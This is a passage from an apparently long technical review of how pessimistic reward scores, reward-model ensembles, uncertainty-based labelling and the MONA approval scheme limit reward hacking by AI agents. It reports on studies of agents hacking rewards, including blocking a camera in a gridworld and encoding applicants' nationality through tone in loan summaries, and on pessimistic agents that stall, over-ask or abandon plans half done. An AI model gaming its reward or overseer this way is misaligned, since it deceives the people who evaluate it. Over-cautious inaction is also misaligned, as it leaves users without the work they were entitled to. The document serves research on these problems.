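Training against the minimum of the ensemble's scores avoided most of the decline seen with a single reward model, but the policy ended up hardly better than it started. After 158 steps, the policy trained with behavior-supported regularization won 56.8% of direct comparisons with the one trained against the minimum. These figures have no margins of error, and the ensembles were again baselines for a competing method.

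In the experiments with a gold model, using the minimum score also led to shorter responses, which Dai and colleagues attribute to its caution. With the variance penalty, responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did with no penalty.

Behavior-supported regularization reduces the performance lost to caution among familiar choices, but it penalizes unfamiliar ones more heavily than an ensemble does. An unsupported token receives a floor value that no reward score can outweigh, so the agent will learn to avoid even an excellent action that requires one. An unusual plan in ordinary words could still be allowed, because support is judged token by token. For example, a command of five tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of one in ten billion, but every token is supported.

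Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward model may be unable to reliably judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt. An agent working on long tasks will often face this situation.

### Compared with a KL penalty

Comparing pessimism with a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the same amount of hacking is more useful than comparing it with an unprotected policy, which is easy to outperform. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, pessimistic ensembles combined with a weak KL penalty performed much better than the strong penalty, but only with labels from the gold model. With human labels, ensembles did not stop the hacking, so those experiments can't show how the two methods perform when they prevent the same amount of it.

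Dai and colleagues compared their method, behavior-supported regularization, with several strengths of KL penalty at equal distances from the starting policy. The KL-penalized policies began to overoptimize at shorter distances, while the gold score under behavior-supported regularization kept rising at longer ones. This fits their explanation that a reward model can be reliable on some responses far from the starting policy, which a KL penalty discourages along with the unreliable ones.

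Pessimism can also lower quality when there is little reward hacking to prevent. In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, with small reward models and the strongest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation reduced the evaluator's score for both kinds of ensemble.

### Choosing the strength without a gold model

Researchers have often used a gold model to set the strength of the penalty, but a developer training on human preferences doesn't have one. The default from Hahami and colleagues, $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, depends only on the KL coefficient $\beta$. But in the opening example, this default would make the agent reject the better action for any $\beta$ below about 0.99, and the experiments above all used a $\beta$ of 0.2 or less.

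Hahami and colleagues let the developer scale $\beta$ to set the amount of pessimism, but the developer must then choose the multiple. They also suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated uncertainty. A developer who uses the default instead needs well-calibrated estimates from the start. Hahami and colleagues make a theoretical argument and ran no experiments to test it.

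Behavior-supported regularization is less sensitive to its settings. Results were similar for floors from −10 to −25 and for thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Improvement was slower with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which Dai and colleagues think excluded some acceptable tokens. It was also slower at 1 in 10 million, perhaps because that threshold let unfamiliar tokens through. The range is wide enough that a developer could choose a setting within it without a gold model, though Dai and colleagues needed one to find the range.

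Watching the learned score is not a substitute. One baseline, constrained PPO, held the learned score near the level at which the gold score had peaked in earlier runs, but the gold score kept changing.

The remaining option is to train policies at different strengths of pessimism and pay people to compare their outputs. A developer needs nearly 800 comparisons for each pair of strengths to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

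### Penalized actions go unlabelled

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model can learn from human feedback only on the responses it generates. Training against a pessimistic score makes uncertain actions rare, so annotators seldom label them and their uncertainty stays high. The loss from rejecting a good action can therefore persist, because few new labels arrive to correct its score.

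The opening example shows how strong this effect can be. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, taken to its optimum, multiplies each action's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Suppose the two actions start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the developer subtracts one standard deviation. This lowers the better action's score to 0.5 and the familiar action's to 0.9, so the agent chooses the familiar action about 3,000 times as often as the better one.

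The mistake would take very few labels to correct. If $n$ labels reduced the uncertainty from 1.0 to $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ and confirmed the score of 1.5, two would raise the lowered score to 0.92, just above the familiar action's 0.90. But the agent chooses the action so rarely that annotators would have to label about 6,000 of the agent's choices in that situation to see it twice. Annotators soon discover that an overrated action is bad, because the agent chooses it often.

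Dwaracherla and colleagues observed a similar trap for one prompt with two possible responses. Their simulated annotator preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. A reward model with no uncertainty estimate still favoured the second after 40,000 comparisons, because the method gathering its data tended to pick responses that already scored highly. An ensemble also favoured the wrong response at times, but its uncertainty prompted further comparisons, which corrected the error. The trap can therefore arise without pessimism, though a penalty makes it worse.

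Developers can label new actions, unlike in offline reinforcement learning, and the actions with uncertain scores are often the most informative to label. Under MONA, labelling them needn't be dangerous, because the approver judges the proposed action rather than its outcome, so nobody has to carry it out. A developer can therefore lower the scores of uncertain actions in training and still send those actions to annotators.

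### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can refer an uncertain action to a stronger judge instead of penalizing it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter reward model reads two responses to the same prompt and estimates the difference in quality, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that make separate scores hard to compare. Its uncertainty estimate grows with the pair's distance from the training data and is meant to capture gaps in what the model has learned, not noise in the labels.

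They tested the system on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to expose reward models that score style above substance. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy and time, by uncertainty | Accuracy and time, at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0%, 518 s | 68.0%, 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6%, 1,113 s | 70.0%, 1,093 s |
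| 26.7% | 76.6%, 2,200 s | 73.5%, 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9%, 3,007 s | 77.1%, 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1%, 5,642 s | 88.1%, 5,642 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so routing by uncertainty loses part of its advantage over random routing when the two are compared by time. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541. The judge can also correct only the pairs it receives, so the reward model's mistakes remain when its uncertainty is low.

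The gains were smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a policy this way. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, the policy's win rate against a reference model was 28.1% with no judge and 29.8% when the judge decided 18.3% of the pairs, which took 21,363 calls. Sending the judge a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%, and sending it a random 6.4% gave 26.5%, lower than with no judge. A stronger judge shouldn't make training worse, so differences of a point or two may well be noise.

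Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that people could replace the judge, but they didn't test this. At the same rate of referral, people would have to make about three times as many comparisons as the 6,766 used to train the reward model. The experiment also used each verdict only once and didn't add it to the reward model's training data, so similar pairs would need new verdicts. The paper proposes retraining on the verdicts as a next step.

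### Labelling fresh and uncertain actions

Retraining the approvers on the agent's latest actions makes those actions familiar to them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods on a 9-billion-parameter policy, using up to 200,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model that simulated human annotators. The offline method collected every label on the starting policy's responses. The periodic method collected labels in rounds of 25,600 on the latest policy's responses. After each round, it retrained the reward model and policy from scratch on all the labels so far.

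The periodic method did much better than the offline one, but Asghari and colleagues consider frequent retraining computationally burdensome. With 200,000 labels, the periodic method takes about eight rounds. Each round reuses all the earlier labels, so the reward model processes about four and a half times as many comparisons as in a single pass. Their online method avoids this by updating both networks a little after every 64 labels. Earlier online methods eventually collapsed, and they prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

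Their best method also chose which responses to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the method selected the pair whose outcome was most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 small heads on one network. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched the performance of the offline method using 200,000. The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. The policy was trained on a single best-estimate score with no deduction for uncertainty, so the result shows the value of labelling uncertain responses but doesn't test combining that with pessimistic scoring.

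Dwaracherla and colleagues earlier found a similar saving in labels with a fixed language model and best-of-100 selection. Their most successful method, double Thompson sampling, picks a random member of a ten-member ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats this until it has a different response to compare. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance reached with 30,000 comparisons of randomly drawn responses. Choosing the most uncertain pair worked well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels on responses already known to be poor.

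This seems to contradict Gleave and Irving, who found that choosing uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random. But they chose from pairs of summaries that people had already compared, while the newer methods choose among many newly generated responses to each prompt. Both newer studies also used simulated annotators, so neither shows how large the saving would be with human annotators.

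Double Thompson sampling also helps when approvers share an error. In the earlier example, all five approvers score the hidden fault C above the ordinary edit A. After 30 failed attempts to find a different top-scoring response, the method picks another response at random, so an annotator still compares C with A. A method that looks only for disagreement could skip C as long as other actions are more disputed.

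Using 3,000 chosen comparisons to match the results of 30,000 ordinary ones saves 27,000 labels but takes more computation, because drawing 100 candidates for each comparison means generating 300,000 responses instead of 60,000. The method saves money if a label costs more than generating and scoring about nine responses, as a careful human judgement almost certainly does.

The chosen comparisons may also be harder to make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for how informative they are can produce unnatural ones, such as whether a very bad sequence of actions is better than an irrelevant one. It adds that annotators working live may have to wait while the system prepares each question.

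### The computing cost of a full ensemble

Standard rules of thumb give a rough estimate of the memory and computation that separate reward models require. In a PPO run where every network has 7 billion parameters, the policy and value network together need about 224 gigabytes of memory, because training stores extra numbers for each weight. The frozen starting policy and one reward model add 28 gigabytes. Four more reward models add another 56, which raises the total by about 22%. They also increase the arithmetic per token by about 40%, since each must process every response. Training five reward models takes five times as much computation as training one.

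An ensemble adds proportionally more computation in best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. Writing a response and scoring it with one equally large reward model take about the same amount of arithmetic, so using five reward models instead of one triples the total. A developer could instead use that computation for more candidates or a larger reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization experiment, a larger reward model worked about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones.

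Small heads on a shared network use far fewer computing resources. The 100 heads that Asghari and colleagues used added well under 5% to the number of parameters. Prompted language models use far more resources. In the RM-Bench test, sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took eleven times as long as using the reward model alone, partly because the service accepted only 200 requests a minute. A panel of five such judges would need five times as many requests for every action.

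## What is known about agents that act over many steps?

Most of the evidence so far concerns single responses. In a long task, approvers must also predict steps the agent hasn't taken yet, so they can disagree about what will happen next even when they all interpret the action itself correctly.

### Forecasting the rest of the task

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct the approval score in MONA. The methods differ mainly in who the approver assumes will finish the task. An approver can predict how well it could finish the task itself after the proposed action. It can also predict how well the agent will do, which lets it approve plans that it can judge but couldn't carry out. In riskier versions, a person or a model completes the task in a simulator, and the result becomes the score.

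An ensemble that mixed these versions would disagree even about familiar actions. Suppose an agent proposes rewriting a program in a language that the approvers can read but not write well. An approver that assumes it must finish the job itself might score this 0.2, while one that assumes the agent will continue might score it 0.9. More training data wouldn't close the gap, because the two approvers are scoring different things. A disagreement penalty would lower the score as if the gap came from ignorance, and so rule out a plan that may be perfectly good.

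Data on how past tasks turned out would improve the forecasts, but it can undo MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. In one version, a frozen model made the decision, and its result became the approval score for the rewriting. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favorably for some applicants than for others.

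A learned approver that accurately predicted those results would reward the same trick. Five such approvers would probably all reward it, so looking for disagreement among them would not detect it.

### Caution about each step or about the whole plan

A developer can take the lowest score at each step and add them up, or add up each approver's scores across the plan and take the lowest total. Suppose one approver scores a plan's two steps 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The first method gives the plan a score of 0, but the second gives it a score of 1 because both approvers' totals are 1.

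The first method can never give a higher result than the second:

$$\sum_t\min_i r_{i,t}\ \le\ \min_i\sum_t r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is approver $i$'s score for step $t$. The inequality holds because an approver's score for each step is at least the minimum for that step, so the approver's total is at least the sum of the minimums.

Adding up the lowest score from each step can give a much lower total than adding up each approver's scores and taking the lowest total, and the gap can grow quickly with the length of the task. If five approvers have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, independent between approvers and between steps, the lowest score at each step is on average 1.16 below the true value, or 116 below over 100 steps. If the developer adds up each approver's scores first, many of the errors cancel, so each total has an error with a standard deviation of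 10 and the lowest total is on average only about 11.6 too low. But if each approver is too strict or too generous by the same amount at every step, nothing cancels and the two methods give the same result.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, scoring each step pessimistically discourages useful extra steps. If running a program's tests once more is worth 1 point, but taking the ensemble's lowest score deducts 1.16, the agent scores higher by skipping the tests.

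MONA avoids this problem because it never adds up the scores. Each approval score already includes a forecast for the rest of the task, so the minimum across the ensemble is a worst case for the rest of the plan. However, the agent takes a new minimum at every step, and the most pessimistic approver may change from one step to the next.

Choosing the action with the highest minimum score at each step can leave a plan half finished. Suppose a risky plan has two actions. One approver scores them at 1 and 0, and the other scores them at 0 and 1, so the plan totals 1 from both. The agent can instead take a safe action at each step, which both approvers score at 0.4, for a total of 0.8. At the first step, both approvers score each plan as if the agent will finish it, so the agent starts the risky one. At the second step, the remaining risky action has a minimum score of 0, so the agent switches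 to the safe action. The two actions it has taken total 1.4 from one approver and 0.4 from the other. The worst case is 0.4, which is lower than for either complete plan. For example, an agent could shut down an old server and then not start its replacement.

Larger steps would help, because shutting down one server and starting the other would then be one action with one score. But a larger step is harder to judge and leaves more room for a hack within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseers can evaluate accurately.

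### What the agent does instead

The effect of pessimism depends on what other actions are available. Suppose the best action has an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to −0.1. If all the reward models score doing nothing at 0, the agent does nothing. In many tasks the situation is unchanged at the next step, so the agent makes the same comparison and does nothing again.

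Asking for help is a better alternative because the answer changes the situation. Whether the agent asks at the right times depends on the score for asking. Suppose a familiar action has a lowered score of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one has a lowered score of −0.1. If asking scores 0.5, the agent takes the familiar action when it can and asks when only the unfamiliar one is available. If asking scores 1, it asks at every step. If asking scores −0.5, it never asks, and it takes the unfamiliar action when that is the only one available.

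A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so a developer can't just set the score for asking to 0.5. Annotators would have to compare asking with acting in the same situations, taking into account the delay a question causes. They might also like polite questions too much, and then every approver in the ensemble could score asking too high.

Even rare false alarms add up in a long task. If the agent stops to ask unnecessarily at 1% of steps, and these errors are independent, it interrupts 63% of 100-step tasks at least once.

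Doing nothing can also be unsafe. For example, once the old server is off, waiting keeps the service offline. If the approvers have all wrongly learned that waiting is harmless, they could all give it a high score, and the agent would wait.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a mathematical account of an agent that combines caution over whole plans with asking for help. Their agent considers many possible models of the world and assigns each a probability, which it updates as it gains experience. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

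$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ is the set of models the agent has kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the long-run value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct. The agent repeats this choice at every step.

For example, suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the first three, and a modest plan is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.8$, the agent keeps only the first two models and picks the bold plan. With $\beta=0.95$, it also keeps the third and picks the modest plan, whose worst case is 0.4.

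At each step, the agent can also let a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the developer already knows is safe. To decide, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their current probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. It hands over control if this value exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive amount. In the example, if following the mentor is worth 0.7, that exceeds the agent's worst case of 0.4 by 0.3. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent hands over control 15% of the time.

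The agent always hands control to the mentor if its own worst case is 0, meaning that no policy guarantees any reward under all the models it has kept. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent in this situation would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, the developer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it never causes the event for the first time, with a probability as close to one as desired. The event can still happen if the mentor causes it. Developers don't need to describe the event in advance, so the result covers failures that nobody has thought of, but it also covers new events that would be beneficial.

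These guarantees require the agent's initial set of world models to include the true one, and its models of the mentor to include the mentor's actual policy. An ensemble of five reward models doesn't meet the first requirement, since all five may be wrong about the same action. The calculation is also intractable in general, and Cohen and Hutter only hope that practical approximations will preserve the results.

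The mentor also has an easier job than an approver in MONA, because the mentor only has to choose its own actions sensibly, while the approver has to recognize a harmful action when the agent proposes it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry one out.

### Noisy approval in a gridworld

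Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval over longer tasks in Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4 by 4 grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

The researchers first found a policy that always pushed exactly one box into the hole, and calculated the value of each situation under that policy. They used these values as exact approval, then added normally distributed noise to imitate a poor overseer. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, which is only one step in MONA.

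With exact approval, the one-step agent did not learn to hack, but agents with longer horizons did. With noisier approval, the one-step agent performed the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some longer horizons gave good performance without hacking, but a developer who can't detect hacking would struggle to find them.

Noise does so much damage in this game because each extra step needed to finish lowers the exact value of a situation by only 0.01 points, while the largest noise level shown has a standard deviation of 0.9, or 90 times as much. If five approvers had independent noise of this size, averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.4, and taking the minimum would reduce it only to about 0.6. Neither would be enough, since both are still far larger than 0.01. The noise is also equally large in every situation, so there would be no especially unreliable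 scores for a disagreement penalty to lower.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with no approval score. It had to look further ahead to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad enough approver can make hacking more likely than having no approver.

### Learned approvers in the same game

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact values with learned ones. One simple classifier estimates the probability that the agent is behaving as intended, and another estimates the probability that it is hacking. The approval score is the first probability minus the second.

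The table compares Heath's best result with a learned approver with reference results from the original MONA project.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because the agent hardly learned to do anything. It succeeded in 11.9% of games, and its average score for the intended task was −0.363. If the rewards are the same as in the original game, these figures correspond to an average of about 48 of the 50 allowed steps per game, so the agent seems to have spent most games wandering until time ran out. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

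Training time could explain much of the difference. The run with the learned approver lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath tested only this game, used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, and ran most settings only once. A fair comparison would train an agent with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps.

The loss can't be attributed to pessimism either, because the learned approver was not an ensemble and nothing lowered its score when it was uncertain. Its second classifier also had to be trained to detect hacking, so someone or something had to recognize hacks in the training data, and MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize them.

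A more informative test would start with an agent that already hacks. Farquhar and colleagues did this with exact approval, and the agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior. A learned approver that achieved the same result would have done more than prevent the agent from learning. To measure how much pessimism hurts performance, a researcher could train one agent on an ensemble's average score and another on its pessimistic score, for the same amount of training, and compare how often each agent hacks, succeeds and fails.

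### Uncertainty about the steps of a solution

Mathematical reasoning provides some evidence about approvers that judge one step at a time. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) asked a 72-billion-parameter mathematical language model whether each of 1,152 solution steps from 150 problems contained an error. Human annotators had marked 129 of the steps as wrong.

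For each step, the model first gave the verdict that counted. It then wrote ten more critiques with more randomness in its choice of words, each ending in a verdict with a probability. Averaging the ten probabilities gives an estimate $p$ that the step contains an error. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.33 when $p$ is 10% or 90%.

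When a wrong verdict and a correct one were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty 68% of the time. Random uncertainty scores gave 52%, and a method that compares the wording of the ten critiques gave 66%. Asking the model how likely its own verdict was to be true gave 33%, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The 68% result is only slightly better than the 62% implied by Gleave and Irving's best correlation for reward models, though the two tests measured different kinds of error.

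The judge was also poor. Its verdicts were right for 78.6% of steps, but approving every step would have been right for 88.8%. Uncertainty estimates might work differently for a more accurate judge. All ten critiques came from the same model, so they would miss any mistake it makes consistently.

Ye and colleagues didn't train a policy against the uncertainty estimates. Their judge also had an easier task than an agent's approver, since it could check a mathematical step for errors without predicting what would happen later.

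Small doubts also accumulate in the paper's standard formula for scoring a whole solution, which multiplies the probabilities that each step is free of errors. At 95% per step, a solution of average length (7.7 steps) scores 67%, and one with 100 steps scores less than 1%.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, comes closest to testing pessimistic scores on an agent that acts over many steps. The preprint claims up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The agent learns five estimates of each action's long-run value, and three simulated annotators score the rewards. The agent then picks actions by

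$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. With the settings in the main experiments, the denominator is simply $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. The method therefore uses disagreement between value estimates, not between reward models.

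Accounting for uncertainty by division instead of subtraction can raise the score of a bad action. An action with an average of 4 and a total spread of 1 gets 2, but one with an average of −4 and the same spread gets −2. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the average is positive. The zero is arbitrary for reward models trained on comparisons, so this formula could reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. A positive score also stays positive however uncertain it is, so the agent would never prefer doing nothing, which scores 0, to an action with a positive average.

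#### Where the 93.6% comes from

The figure comes from a single 10 by 10 gridworld. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each step, and earns 4 for each visit to any of three traps, even though the true objective penalizes those visits. In the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average, and the agent with discounting visited them 274 times.

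The design makes the traps easy to detect. One annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, while the other two annotators are equally consistent everywhere. The typical spread of the three scores is about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement among the annotators shows where the traps are. According to the appendix, all three annotators' scores are centered on the true reward. If so, averaging the scores would have been enough to reveal the traps.

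Another experiment tested the two kinds of disagreement separately. With discounting based only on the five value estimates, the agent visited traps 4 times, compared with 16.2 times for an ordinary agent and about 0 for the full method. This suggests that an ensemble can make an agent avoid bad rewards without help from the simulated annotators, though the experiment used a very simple game.

#### The cost in reward

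The average observed reward on the large grid fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of the lost reward came from the traps, which the method is meant to make the agent avoid. But 1.23 is too low for an agent that always reaches the goal. Such an agent would average at least 2, even without visiting a trap, because it loses at most 8 points over an episode of at most 80 steps.

In a separate comparison, the true return was −4.0 with discounting and −19.8 without it. A return of −4.0 is what an agent gets for taking 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. The agent may have stopped hacking without achieving anything, as in Heath's experiment, although the paper describes it as reaching the goal.

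The reported numbers also conflict with one another. In the same comparison, the observed return with discounting was 9.1, which would fit an agent that reached the goal quickly. The paper defines the gap between observed and true return as their absolute difference. That difference would be 13.1 here, but the paper reports 3.2. For the large grid, one table gives 10 trap visits with discounting in the final 100 episodes and another gives 274. These conflicts make the 93.6% figure hard to rely on.

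Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On one robot, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while agents using the method stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the return of an agent that walks properly, based on a separate policy trained with a penalty for jerky movements. He interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. The robot tests measured returns and didn't count hacking incidents, so they don't support the 93.6% figure.

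### Language-model agents

The language-model agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments worked on tasks with only two steps. In the coding task, one fixed language model judged the tests the agent wrote. In the loan task, one fixed model checked each summary for references to nationality. Both judges missed important faults, but MONA still prevented the agent from learning the two-step hacks. These experiments show that approval doesn't have to catch every fault, but they provide no evidence about ensembles or pessimistic scores because each task had only one judge.

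Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They considered the risks from those systems limited and thought that MONA might reduce performance. They advised improving monitoring first, and considering MONA earlier only where a developer can't tolerate even rare failures that the agent disguises.
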